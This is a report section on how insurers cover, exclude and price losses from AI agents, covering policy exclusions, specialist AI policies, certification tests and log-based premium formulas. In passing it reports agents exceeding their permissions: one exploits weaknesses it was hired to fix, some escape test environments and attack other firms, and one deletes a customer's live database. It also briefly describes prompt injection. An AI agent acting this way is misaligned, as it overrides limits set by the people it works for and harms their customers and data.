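Insurers can discourage false answers cheaply by accepting most applications without checking them and investigating only the companies that make a claim. If an important answer turns out to be false, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue consider this an efficient way to keep applicants honest. It works less well against innocent mistakes, which are likely in a large company where nobody knows about every forgotten server. The insurer also discovers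 the false answer too late to prevent the attack.

Lawyers often make it hard for insurers to learn from breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of people who respond to cyberattacks and published the results in 2023. After a breach, a company usually calls a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators so that their findings will be legally privileged and customers who sue can't use them in court. To protect the privilege, lawyers restrict who may see the findings and often tell investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements. The insurer may pay for the whole investigation without finding out how the attackers got in.

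The insurer also has mixed interests. If it also covers the company's legal liability, a frank report could help the people suing and increase what the insurer has to pay. Secrecy can save it money on that claim, but leaves every insurer with less information for pricing future policies and choosing which precautions to require.

The Andover fire had a different outcome because a public body investigated it. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority weighed Ocado's commercial interests against the public interest, and within six months it published a report covering the cause, the failed detection and the sprinkler shutdown. Any insurer of a robot warehouse could read the report and ask its customer who was allowed to close the sprinkler valve.

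## Which losses from AI agents do insurers cover and exclude?

Most insurance for AI agents in late 2026 still comes from policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have started to exclude AI losses from some of those policies, while a smaller group sells policies that explicitly cover such losses. So a business can hold several policies and still not know whether any would pay for an agent's mistake.

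### Cover that nobody priced

Suppose an accounting firm gives an agent access to its files and email. If the agent invents a deduction and a client owes a tax penalty as a result, the client's claim belongs under the firm's professional liability policy. If the agent emails one client's records to another, the firm would turn to its cyber policy. A defamatory post on the firm's website could fall under general liability. If the firm's shares drop after news of such an incident, investors may sue the directors, who have a separate directors' and officers' (D&O) policy.

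These are all examples of silent coverage. The law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that cover usually depends on the legal nature of a claim, regardless of the technology involved. The same mistake can therefore fall under different policies depending on how the injured party's lawyer words the complaint.

More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies, according to Trout and colleagues, cited in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). This figure can only be a rough estimate, because insurers' records rarely show which claims involved AI.

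That lack of records is one reason insurers want to end silent coverage. An insurer that set its premiums for human accountants may now be paying for agents' errors without noticing. It can't tell which industries use agents most, and its staff learn little from AI claims scattered across four departments. Underwriters may also be too relaxed about AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed that risk adequately. In another survey, however, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

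Insurers had the same trouble with hacking. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) recounts how, about 20 years ago, insurers realised that ordinary property and liability policies were covering cyber losses they had never priced. They added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies, but disputes over unclear wording went on for years. Insurers still don't agree on what a "cyber event" is.

Insurers are moving faster this time. Some British insurers are writing AI cover into their main commercial policies, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

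### Three standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard US liability forms and has no connection with the body that publishes the robot safety standards. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which its parent company, Verisk, described for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026):

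| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement in advertisements. An insurer that worries mainly about AI-written marketing can use CG 40 48 and still cover bodily injury. Products and completed operations insurance covers harm from goods already sold and work already finished.

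The forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. An agent built on a language model clearly fits. A fraud filter that only returns a score might also fit, if a score counts as a response. Trout and colleagues point out that the definition treats a chatbot that waits for the next question the same as an agent that carries out a plan. An insurer can't use it to exclude such agents while still covering such chatbots.

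For many businesses that use agents, these exclusions remove less coverage than they seem to. General liability insurance typically doesn't pay for purely financial losses, so a business whose agent overpays suppliers or misprices an order loses no coverage for those mistakes. The exclusions matter much more when an agent controls physical equipment or publishes text.

### How far does "arising out of" reach?

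All three forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. Courts interpret that phrase broadly and require only some causal connection, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). The exclusions can therefore apply even when AI is only a minor cause of the harm.

Suppose a builder uses a chatbot to estimate the steel for a storage platform and does everything else in the usual way. The platform later collapses and injures someone. If the estimate was too low, the insurer can refuse to pay, even though the chatbot did perhaps an hour's work on a job that took months. If the estimate was right and the platform collapsed because a worker left a bolt loose, the exclusion shouldn't apply. It is harder to say whether the exclusion applies if a low estimate and a loose bolt both contributed to the collapse.

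Cost estimates are a realistic example. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that estimating was the most common use of AI among contractors, at 24%, in a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders.

An insurer wouldn't win every such dispute. Courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, which counts against the broad reading of "arising out of". Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was no leading case yet on how courts would apply the AI exclusions.

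### Exclusions that go further

The insurer W.R. Berkley has written what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for its directors and officers (D&O), errors and omissions (E&O) and fiduciary liability policies. The exclusion removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", no matter who used or developed the AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the wording.

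Two features make the exclusion very broad. The word "alleged" may let the insurer refuse a claim as soon as someone accuses the policyholder of using AI, even if the accusation is wrong. The exclusion also applies to anyone's use of AI, including that of suppliers and strangers. An accountant who never uses AI could lose cover by relying on figures that a client produced with it. Other parts of the exclusion apply to a policyholder that fails to spot AI content from someone else, or that has poor internal rules on AI.

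A business that uses agents could lose more from Berkley's exclusion than from ISO's, because E&O policies do pay for financial losses. According to Stoel Rives' *AI and Insurance*, insurers have also added AI exclusions to small-business package policies and to cyber and technology E&O policies, where the exclusions remove coverage for media claims over AI-generated content. Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions.

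### How many policies have an AI exclusion?

Nobody seems to know how many policies carry an AI exclusion. The best available figures are counts of filings, the documents that insurers send to state regulators before they use a new form. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 AI exclusion records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

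*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 filing records, although its headline refers to policies. An insurer that files one form in every state creates dozens of records. The total works out at about 47 records per jurisdiction, so a few dozen insurers could account for all of them. Insurers may then add a filed form to many policies or none.

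By April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use AI exclusions, which suggests that the exclusions could become widespread. State regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, and by one estimate ISO's forms underlie roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

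Insurers also have reasons not to use the forms. McMullin expects rapid adoption overall but says a policy with a sweeping AI exclusion is harder to sell when nearly every customer uses AI. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

Even an exact count would miss some reductions in cover. Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover by rewriting a definition or an application question, without adding a clause labelled "AI exclusion" that the customer would notice.

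### Why agents fit cyber policies badly

Most cyber policies are written for a security event, such as an attack on a server or an employee who breaks into files to steal them. An agent can do the same damage with access that its owner gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes private data. No hacker is involved, and the agent had permission to be in the network, at least at first.

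A company attacked by someone else's agent has a simpler claim, because nobody there gave the agent permission to enter and the attack looks like any other break-in. Its insurer may still have to decide whether software can be an "attacker". By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies without direct instructions, though they reported no damage.

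Three insurers have described how they are responding:

- **QBE** says that if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, the cyber policy still covers the losses. Its global head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". QBE is also adding protection for some specific AI exposures.
- **Beazley** says customers want AI included in broad cyber policies, and that it is developing new cover as new risks appear.
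- **MSIG** is reviewing its wording. Its head of cyber for North America expects insurers to keep doing so as AI learns to find weaknesses and attack them unaided.

QBE's position is clear for losses that involve a conventional incident, but it doesn't help a customer whose agent causes a loss without one. Beazley and MSIG have given only a general direction. Most cyber insurers are clarifying their existing wording and have not added exclusions, but Claims Journal reports that some are discussing two. One would apply when a single AI model causes losses at many organisations at once. The other concerns costly decisions by an agent that is working as designed, which some insurers may classify as a "non-cyber event".

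By contrast, the cyber insurer Coalition announced endorsements in December 2026 that expand its AI cover and state it explicitly, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026).

In February 2026 the insurer Chaucer and Armilla, a company that specialises in AI liability insurance, launched Vanguard AI, a package with separate policies for cyber and AI losses. Chaucer's cyber policy pays for break-ins, outages and failures of technology services. Armilla's policy pays for harm from an AI model's behaviour, including an agent's actions, "where no cyber event has occurred". If an incident involves both, rules agreed in advance divide the claim according to the harm. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) gives limits of $10 million for the cyber policy and $25 million or more for the AI policy.

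Separate limits keep a large AI claim from using up coverage the customer may need after a ransomware attack. The customer still has to show which kind of harm it suffered, but two insurers that have agreed on the rules are less likely to delay payment while they argue.

### Policies that name AI

Three of the specialist policies differ in who can buy them and what they pay for:

| | Armilla | HSB | Testudo |
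|---|---|---|---|
| Intended customers | AI developers, and mid-sized and large companies that use AI | Small and mid-sized businesses that use AI | Larger companies that use generative AI |
| What it pays for | Claims over model errors, harmful outputs and agents' mistakes, plus some regulatory costs | Claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Claims over AI-generated outputs |
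| Reported limit | $25 million per organisation | Partner insurers can approve up to $100,000 themselves | $9.25 million per customer |
| Apparent gap | Most of the customer's own losses | Purely financial losses, and the customer's own | The customer's own losses |

Armilla and Testudo are coverholders, firms that issue policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's. Armilla's cover is the broadest of the three. Armilla AI (2026) lists claims from agents' "incorrect decisions, improper tool use, or escalation errors" and damage to other people's property. The policy pays before a customer's traditional policies do. The cover includes independent certification of each customer's AI system.

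HSB, which belongs to the reinsurer Munich Re, designed its policy to restore the coverage that the ISO exclusions remove. Its product page describes a cleaning robot that misreads its surroundings and hits a customer, and an AI system that sets off a sprinkler and soaks customers' belongings. Other insurers sell the policy to their own clients, and Jones reports in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* that they can approve limits up to $100,000 without asking HSB. HSB may agree to higher limits, but $100,000 would cover only a small part of a serious injury claim like the technician's $1.5 million lawsuit.

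Testudo's cover comes from the insurers Apollo, Atrium and QBE, according to Atrium. QBE therefore backs separate AI insurance even though it considers AI an extension of ordinary cyber risk. The two positions are compatible because Testudo mainly replaces general liability cover.

Newer products are designed specifically for agents. Cowbell announced a standalone policy in November 2026 for US businesses whose agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, and Munich Re's aiSure covers AI systems that prove inaccurate.

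PYMNTS reports that limits across the market run from $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. These ranges don't show which premium goes with which limit, so they give a buyer little idea of what a given amount of cover costs. Trout and colleagues call the products expensive, scarce and often narrow, and estimate that the largest companies will need limits 10 to 100 times as high.

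Armilla and HSB advertise what their policies cover but say much less about what they exclude. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, such as false outputs, outages and systematic defects, because one failure could affect thousands of customers. But Armilla advertises cover for false outputs. One policy sold as AI liability insurance could therefore cover a claim that another excludes.

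### An agent deletes a customer's database

Suppose the car-parts factory keeps its stock and order records with a small software company. The company gives an agent an administrator's login and asks it to clear out old test data, but the agent deletes the factory's live database. The factory spends $150,000 rebuilding the records and loses $400,000 of income while production is stopped, so it demands $550,000 from the software company. The amounts are invented, but the mistake resembles one that Replit's coding agent made.

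| Policy | Who holds it | Would it pay? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech E&O | Software company | Probably | Whether the agent's mistake is an error in the company's service, and whether the policy excludes AI |
| Cyber | Software company | Doubtful | Whether a deletion with a valid login is a security event |
| General liability | Software company | Almost certainly not | Whether data is tangible property |
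| AI liability from Armilla | Software company | Probably | Whether this was an "incorrect decision" or "improper tool use" |
| AI liability from HSB | Software company | Probably not | Whether lost data is property damage |
| Cyber | Factory | Possibly | Whether it covers a supplier's failure without an attack |
| Property and business income | Factory | No | Whether anything suffered physical damage |

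Of the software company's ordinary policies, technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) is the most likely to cover the loss. The insurer might argue that no employee made an error. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that liability policies are written with human decision-makers in mind and may not clearly cover a system that acts without real-time human input. The company could credibly reply that an employee chose to give the agent an administrator's login.

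At least one insurer, Westfield Specialty, would probably accept the claim. Jeff Kulikowski of Westfield said in Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026) that his company treats AI mistakes within a professional service as service errors. But if the policy included Berkley's absolute exclusion, the policyholder would have almost no argument for coverage.

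If an AI agent uses a valid login to delete a company's data without permission, the company's cyber claim depends on what the policy means by "unauthorised". The agent's access is authorised, so the company would have to argue that the deletion itself counts, as it might if an employee used a real password to wipe a server. That comparison is weak because the agent isn't trying to harm anyone. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, and the company would have a much better claim under one of those.

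General liability insurance wouldn't cover the loss of a database deleted by an AI agent, even without the AI exclusion CG 40 47. These policies typically cover injury and damage only if an "occurrence" causes them, as in the wording used by DAN RRG (2025), an insurer for the diving industry. The standard US form says that electronic data is not tangible property, so deleting a database isn't property damage. If the database had held robot settings, and a robot arm had hit a worker after they were deleted, there would be a bodily injury, and the exclusion could decide the claim.

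Armilla's policy explicitly lists agents' mistakes and fits the factory's demand best. It might not reimburse the software company for its own overtime and recovery costs, since the listed cover is mostly for claims by others. HSB's definition of AI includes any statistical model that "takes an autonomous action", which would include the agent, but its policy doesn't cover financial losses. Testudo's policy covers claims over AI-generated outputs. A language model deletes a database by writing a command, which is text, so the software company could argue that the command was an output.

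Most of these answers could change if an outsider had hidden the instruction to delete the database in a file that the agent read. Because there would then be an attacker, the software company's cyber policy would be much more likely to pay, and under Vanguard AI the claim could move from Armilla to Chaucer. The company would need logs of what the agent read and did to show whether this had happened. It would also need those logs for a claim against the agent's developer, who may respond that the company gave the agent too much access.

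Suppose the agent makes the same mistake with 30 customers. Policies often contain an aggregation clause, which treats related losses as one claim. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. If each of the 30 customers loses $200,000, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $2 million limit per claim, the insurer pays $2 million for a single claim but $4.5 million for 30 separate ones. If each customer loses only $40,000, the company is better off with a single claim, which pays $1.15 million, because 30 separate claims would all fall below the deductible. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers settle this in the policy, for example by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

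## How can an insurer price an AI agent without a claims history?

An insurer can test an AI agent before it starts work, much as fire tests let FM cover warehouses that had never burned. It can also study logs of what the agent has already done. The insurer can use either method to estimate the expected loss and set a premium without any past claims. Both methods are better at estimating losses from small, frequent mistakes than from rare, expensive ones.

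### From an error rate to an expected loss

Suppose the car-parts factory lets an agent pay its suppliers' invoices. The insurer has a tester run the agent on 2,000 invoices with known correct answers, and the agent pays the wrong amount on eight of them, an error rate of 0.4%. The factory receives 60,000 invoices a year, and each wrong payment costs about $150 to find and recover (the figures are invented):

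0.004 × 60,000 × $150 = $36,000 a year.

Eight errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.17% and 0.79%, which puts the expected loss between about $15,500 and $71,000. If the tester ran 20,000 invoices and found 80 errors, the range for the expected loss would narrow to $28,500–$45,000. Software tests cost little to repeat, so an insurer can run far more of them than FM could run warehouse fire tests.

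Extra tests help much less with rare mistakes. Suppose the agent also has a one-in-a-million chance per invoice of sending $500,000 to a fraudster. That adds $30,000 a year to the expected loss, but 2,000 tests have only a 0.2% chance of revealing the mistake.

Testers look for such mistakes by red teaming, which means trying to make the agent fail. Red teaming can show how large a loss might be but not how often it will happen, because testers pick the hardest cases and most of a supplier's invoices are ordinary.

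### Insuring a promised level of accuracy

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 under the name aiSure. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation to actuaries by one of the company's underwriters, describes two versions. In one, a company that sells an AI model promises its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re covers the compensation if the model falls short. In the other, a business insures itself against poor performance by a model it uses.

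TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric-car batteries, bought the first kind of cover. Carrier Management (2022) reported that Munich Re backed TWAICE's guarantee that the estimates were accurate. Munich Re's example of the second kind is a bank that wants to replace the property valuers it uses for mortgages with its own AI model. The bank's professional indemnity insurance had protected it when a valuer set a price too high, and it worries about losing that protection.

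Suppose the company that sells the invoice agent guarantees an error rate of no more than 0.5%. In the first year the rate is 0.8%, so the agent makes 480 errors when the guarantee allowed 300. At $150 each, the 180 extra errors cost $27,000. The seller pays the factory, and the insurer reimburses the seller.

If the agent's true error rate stayed at the 0.4% measured in the test, it would make about 240 errors a year and would exceed the 300 that trigger a claim in fewer than one year out of 5,000. The insurer is therefore mainly covering the chance that the agent performs worse at work than it did in the test. If the insurer puts a 10% chance on the rate doubling to 0.8%, the expected payment is $2,700 a year. That 10% is the insurer's judgement rather than a result of the test.

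Prosiegel gives two reasons why a model's performance might change. The inputs may differ from its training data (covariate shift), or the right answer for the same input may change (concept drift). For example, the same house is worth less after the market falls. The podcast Data Science Conversations, in an episode about Munich Re, mentions an AI valuation system that lost more than $300 million because it failed to adjust to falling prices.

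To judge an AI model's risks, Munich Re's underwriters review how the developer prepared the data, trained the model, and monitors and updates it. They then look at stress tests and how the results vary over time and across parts of the data. An average accuracy of 99% is less reassuring if the model is only 90% accurate on the kind of case the customer handles most.

The insurer Mosaic now sells this cover to AI developers, with up to €15 million per policy. According to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*, the policy has "parametric-style automatic triggers", so it pays when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told the newspaper that the company sets the threshold for each customer, based on the model and on what the developer has promised.

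This design avoids most arguments about who was at fault, but it works only if someone eventually learns the right answer. The factory will find out that it overpaid a supplier, but it may never find out that an agent chose the worse of two suppliers. Munich Re says its cover suits frequent, low-severity losses. A battery model gives one kind of answer, which a customer can check against the battery. An agent that writes code, sends emails and moves money can fail in many ways, and no single accuracy figure describes them all.

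### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 is a standard written for this broader kind of agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, which cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

One of the controls concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. It calls for specific safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against its sources, and the agent must then pass third-party tests. Trout and colleagues compared AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and frameworks and found that only AIUC-1 set scores an agent had to reach. ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations.

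AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), shows how the controls apply to an agent that issues refunds. The risk is that the agent pays a refund without authority or uses the wrong payment tool. The company must show that it has restricted the agent to approved tools, limited its transactions and recorded every use of a tool. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority and reach restricted data.

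Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC's staff look for gaps, help the company close them, and run the technical tests. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC authorised, then examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. The audit is annual, but AIUC repeats the technical tests and revises the standard every three months.

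The result can determine whether a company gets cover, because some insurers offer AI policies to companies that earn the certificate. It can also lower the price. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared certification to airbags and anti-lock brakes, which earn drivers a better rate on car insurance.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced in 2026 that businesses could insure its agents' actions. It said the agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, based on real AI failures. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* explains that insurers used the results to underwrite agents that ElevenLabs' customers use for work such as customer support, sales and scheduling.

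To set a price, an underwriter would need the number of failures in each category as well as the number of tests. If the 5,835 tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417. Even if the agents passed every one, the true failure rate in a category could be as high as 0.7%. For a business that takes 100,000 calls a year, that would be up to 700 failures. The real figure is probably much lower, because these tests are attacks and most callers are not attackers, but the tests alone don't show how much lower.

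The tested agents also have to resemble the ones customers run. A clinic and a bank may both use ElevenLabs, but each writes its own instructions and connects the agent to its own systems. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that testing only the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment has adequate controls. The same limit applies to testing a platform, so a certificate for ElevenLabs is good evidence about the safeguards its customers share but weaker evidence about a clinic's agent that can also change prescriptions.

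Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises a different concern in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, which is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if agents it certified caused claims.

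That reply is partly convincing, and the arrangement has a reputable precedent in insurance. FM writes its own data sheets, certifies products through FM Approvals and insures the buildings that contain them. But FM has a reason to test strictly because it pays when those buildings burn. AIUC's incentive depends on how much of each claim it pays itself rather than leaving to other insurers.

### A pricing formula built on tests

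*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by Cristian Trout and 36 co-authors, explains how insurers could turn such tests into premiums. Trout and three of the co-authors work for AIUC, which sells the kind of testing the report recommends, and the report discloses this conflict. The other co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, but only Trout is responsible for every claim in the report.

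The report's formula is:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms are the expected loss from the invoice example. Insurers can estimate severity using claims that don't involve AI. For example, a chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted article creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Red teaming helps set the upper end of the severity estimate. To estimate probability, Trout and colleagues recommend performance evaluations, which measure how often the agent fails on the tasks it will actually do.

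One proposal is for insurers to measure exposure by how much a business uses its agents, for example by the number of requests sent to the model. Revenue is a poor substitute, because two law firms with the same revenue would pay the same premium even if one used an agent twice a week to summarise documents and the other had agents answering clients all day. Pricing by usage resembles car insurance by the mile, and it would need data from the companies that run the models.

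The other three terms adjust the price:

- **System** reflects the agent's design, including how much it does without approval and what safeguards it has.
- **Sector** reflects where it works. A mistake in financial services can lead to regulatory penalties that a mistake in stock control would not.
- **Accumulation** is an extra charge for correlated losses, which the report considers the most uncertain part of the price.

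Suppose the invoice agent has good safeguards, for which the insurer multiplies the price by 0.85. The sector multiplier is 1.1, the accumulation multiplier is 1.2 and the profit margin is 10% (all invented):

($36,000 × 0.85 × 1.1 × 1.2) ÷ 0.9 = $44,880.

If the tester measured the 0.4% error rate with the safeguards switched on, the rate already reflects them, and applying the 0.85 discount counts them twice. The formula also has no separate term for the insurer's expenses, so the profit margin would have to cover them. The report presents the formula as a sketch, and a working version would need to fix both problems.

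Discounts of this size are realistic in other kinds of insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security. Under the report's proposal, discounts for agents would depend on how well a safeguard works. One example is protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Some defences only look for suspicious text, which an inventive attacker can get past. Others separate the agent's instructions from the data it reads, so that the data can't change what the agent does.

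Trout and colleagues argue that tests will remain useful even after insurers have plenty of claims, because insurers can test the current version of an agent, while past claims come from older versions. They are probably right about frequent errors, but a test score is a much weaker substitute for claims when losses are rare and severe.

### Pricing one task from its log

An agent that reads ten files poses far less risk than one that deletes a database, but a premium based on average usage doesn't reflect this difference. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a June 2026 study by Binyan Xu and three colleagues, proposes "trace-economic underwriting", which prices each customer's task separately using the log, or trace, of the agent's actions.

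Fixed rules first give every action a score, *r*:

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

Here α measures how hard the action is to undo. It is 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. The terms in brackets measure how much the action affects (β), how uncertain the agent is (γ), when in the task the action comes (δ) and how clearly the log ties any harm to the agent (ε). The weights *w* depend on the type of work, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing always scores zero.

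The method then calculates a risk figure for the whole task, *R*, by adding 60% of the average score for all actions to 40% of the average score for the riskiest fifth. The extra weight on the riskiest actions keeps many harmless steps from averaging out a single dangerous one. The chance of a loss is p = σ(6R − 3).

The expected claim is:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E(min(max(S − D, 0), C))

The insurer multiplies the chance of a loss by *v*, a discount for losses that are hard to trace to the agent, and by 1 − ρ, the share that the customer does not bear. It then multiplies the result by the average insured loss, which is the loss *S* minus the deductible *D*, up to the limit *C*.

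The premium adds a margin θ and a charge for very bad outcomes:

P = (1 + θ) × L + λ × T + administrative costs

*T* is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (CVaR₉₅), and λ sets how much of *T* the customer pays for.

The study applies the method to a coding agent that has to repair the way a program reads dates and then update a live database. The agent takes ten actions:

| Actions | How hard to undo (α) | Score (r) |
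|---|---|---|
| Six searches and file reads | 0 | 0 |
| Edit to the program | 0.15 | 0.081 |
| Test run | 0 | 0 |
| Update to the live database | 0.90 | 0.621 |
| Final check of the database | 0 | 0 |

The update scores highest because it overwrites real records, and the agent hasn't tried it on a copy first. With $29,200 at stake, the calculation runs:

R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

p = σ(6 × 0.290 − 3) = 22.1%

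L = 0.221 × $29,200 = $6,453

P = 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

This version has no deductible and no discount for doubtful causes. If the customer paid a $2,000 deductible and 10% of the rest, and *v* were 0.9, the expected claim would fall to about $4,870.

Hardly anyone would pay $12,324 to insure a task with $29,200 at stake. Having an engineer check the update before it runs would be cheaper. The study assumes this check would cost $80, and its method would stop the agent for one when the estimated chance of a loss exceeds 15% and the next action is hard to undo. The database update raises the estimate from 5.9% to 22.6%, so the agent would have to wait for the engineer.

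That outcome depends on a questionable calculation. The riskiest fifth of ten actions is two actions, but the calculation uses only the worst one. Using both lowers the tail average from 0.621 to 0.351, the chance of a loss to about 13%, and the expected loss to about $3,800. Because the chance of a loss would then stay below 15%, the agent would update the live database without a check.

### What do the results show?

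The study tested its prices on 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat premium for every user of the same product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices based on the logs.

The comparison is an easy test of the method. The simulation gave each task a hidden chance of failure, then used that number both to generate the agent's actions, with some random noise, and to calculate the correct loss. The $569 figure therefore shows that the formula works if logs reveal risk as clearly as the simulation assumes, but it doesn't show that real logs do.

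The flat premium was also a weak baseline. In the study's scenarios, the expected loss is about $75,200 for a financial task, $2,900 for a coding task and $300 for a document task, so a single price near the average of $19,900 is badly wrong for all three. An insurer could correct much of that error by asking on the application form what the agent does.

The risk score was less predictive on real logs. The researchers tested it on 5,000 logs from coding agents. Given one failed run and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A neural network trained on the same logs reached 68%, but its reasoning is harder to explain to a customer who disputes a price. Both results also measure how well failed coding tasks were identified, rather than financial losses.

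In another test, the researchers used 1,000 real coding logs to calculate the effect of having someone review the riskiest tasks before they caused harm. Reviewing 18.8% of tasks would have cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,069. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database change and payment for review would have required reviewing 25.7% of tasks and left that average loss at $5,018.

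Nobody actually stopped these agents, and the logs included no insurance claims. The researchers used rules to assign each log a dollar loss and assumed that a review would prevent a set share of it. They used the same loss estimates to choose which tasks to review and to measure how much the reviews saved. The result supports reviewing a few well-chosen tasks, but an insurer shouldn't expect a 72% reduction in practice.

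An expert checked 300 of the assigned labels and left 295 unchanged, which shows that the rules are reasonable to someone who knows the field. The check can't confirm the dollar amounts, as the study acknowledges, because only paid claims could.

With λ at 0.3, as in the database example, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of the paper's simulated periods. Raising λ to 1 increased that to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. A good estimate of the average loss did not protect the simulated insurers from expensive claims. They had no capital or reinsurance, however, so real insurers would survive more often.

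### Why the agent needs a defined role

The study argues that an insurer can use logs to price an agent only if the agent has a defined role. A role fixes the type of task, limits what the agent may do, and makes its logs comparable with one another. An insurer could price an agent that issues refunds for a shop this way, but not a general assistant with access to everything on a company's network.

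Part of the argument is mathematical. The number of logs an insurer needs, *n*, grows roughly as:

n ∝ d × B⁴ ÷ Δ²

*B* is the largest possible loss, Δ measures how much more accurate prices based on logs could be than a flat price, and *d* is the number of features in a log. If the insurer records five features of each action and the role allows at most 20 actions, *d* can't exceed 100. Without a role, *d* has no upper limit, and neither does the number of logs the insurer may need. *B* matters even more. If it doubles while Δ stays the same, the insurer may need 16 times as many logs, which is a good reason to cap what an agent can spend.

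The proof assumes that the tasks are independent and come from the same unchanging process. Tasks aren't independent if many customers share a flaw, and a new model version changes the process. Even for an agent with a narrow role, old logs may not predict new losses.

A list of permitted tools and tasks also lets the customer and the claims adjuster check which activities the policy covers. An insurer could use statistics to summarise a general assistant's behaviour in a few numbers, but neither of them could tell from those numbers what was covered.

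A robot cell has this kind of definition built in, because the arm repeats known movements behind a fence. For an agent, permissions do the work of the fence. Suppose the shop's payment system rejects any refund above $200 and stops after 500 refunds a day. If staff would notice a fault within three days, the most the agent could wrongly pay out is:

$200 × 500 × 3 = $300,000.

An insurer can rely on that figure without knowing anything about the AI model, as long as the payment system enforces the limits. Instructing the agent not to exceed $200 is much weaker protection, as the Replit case showed.

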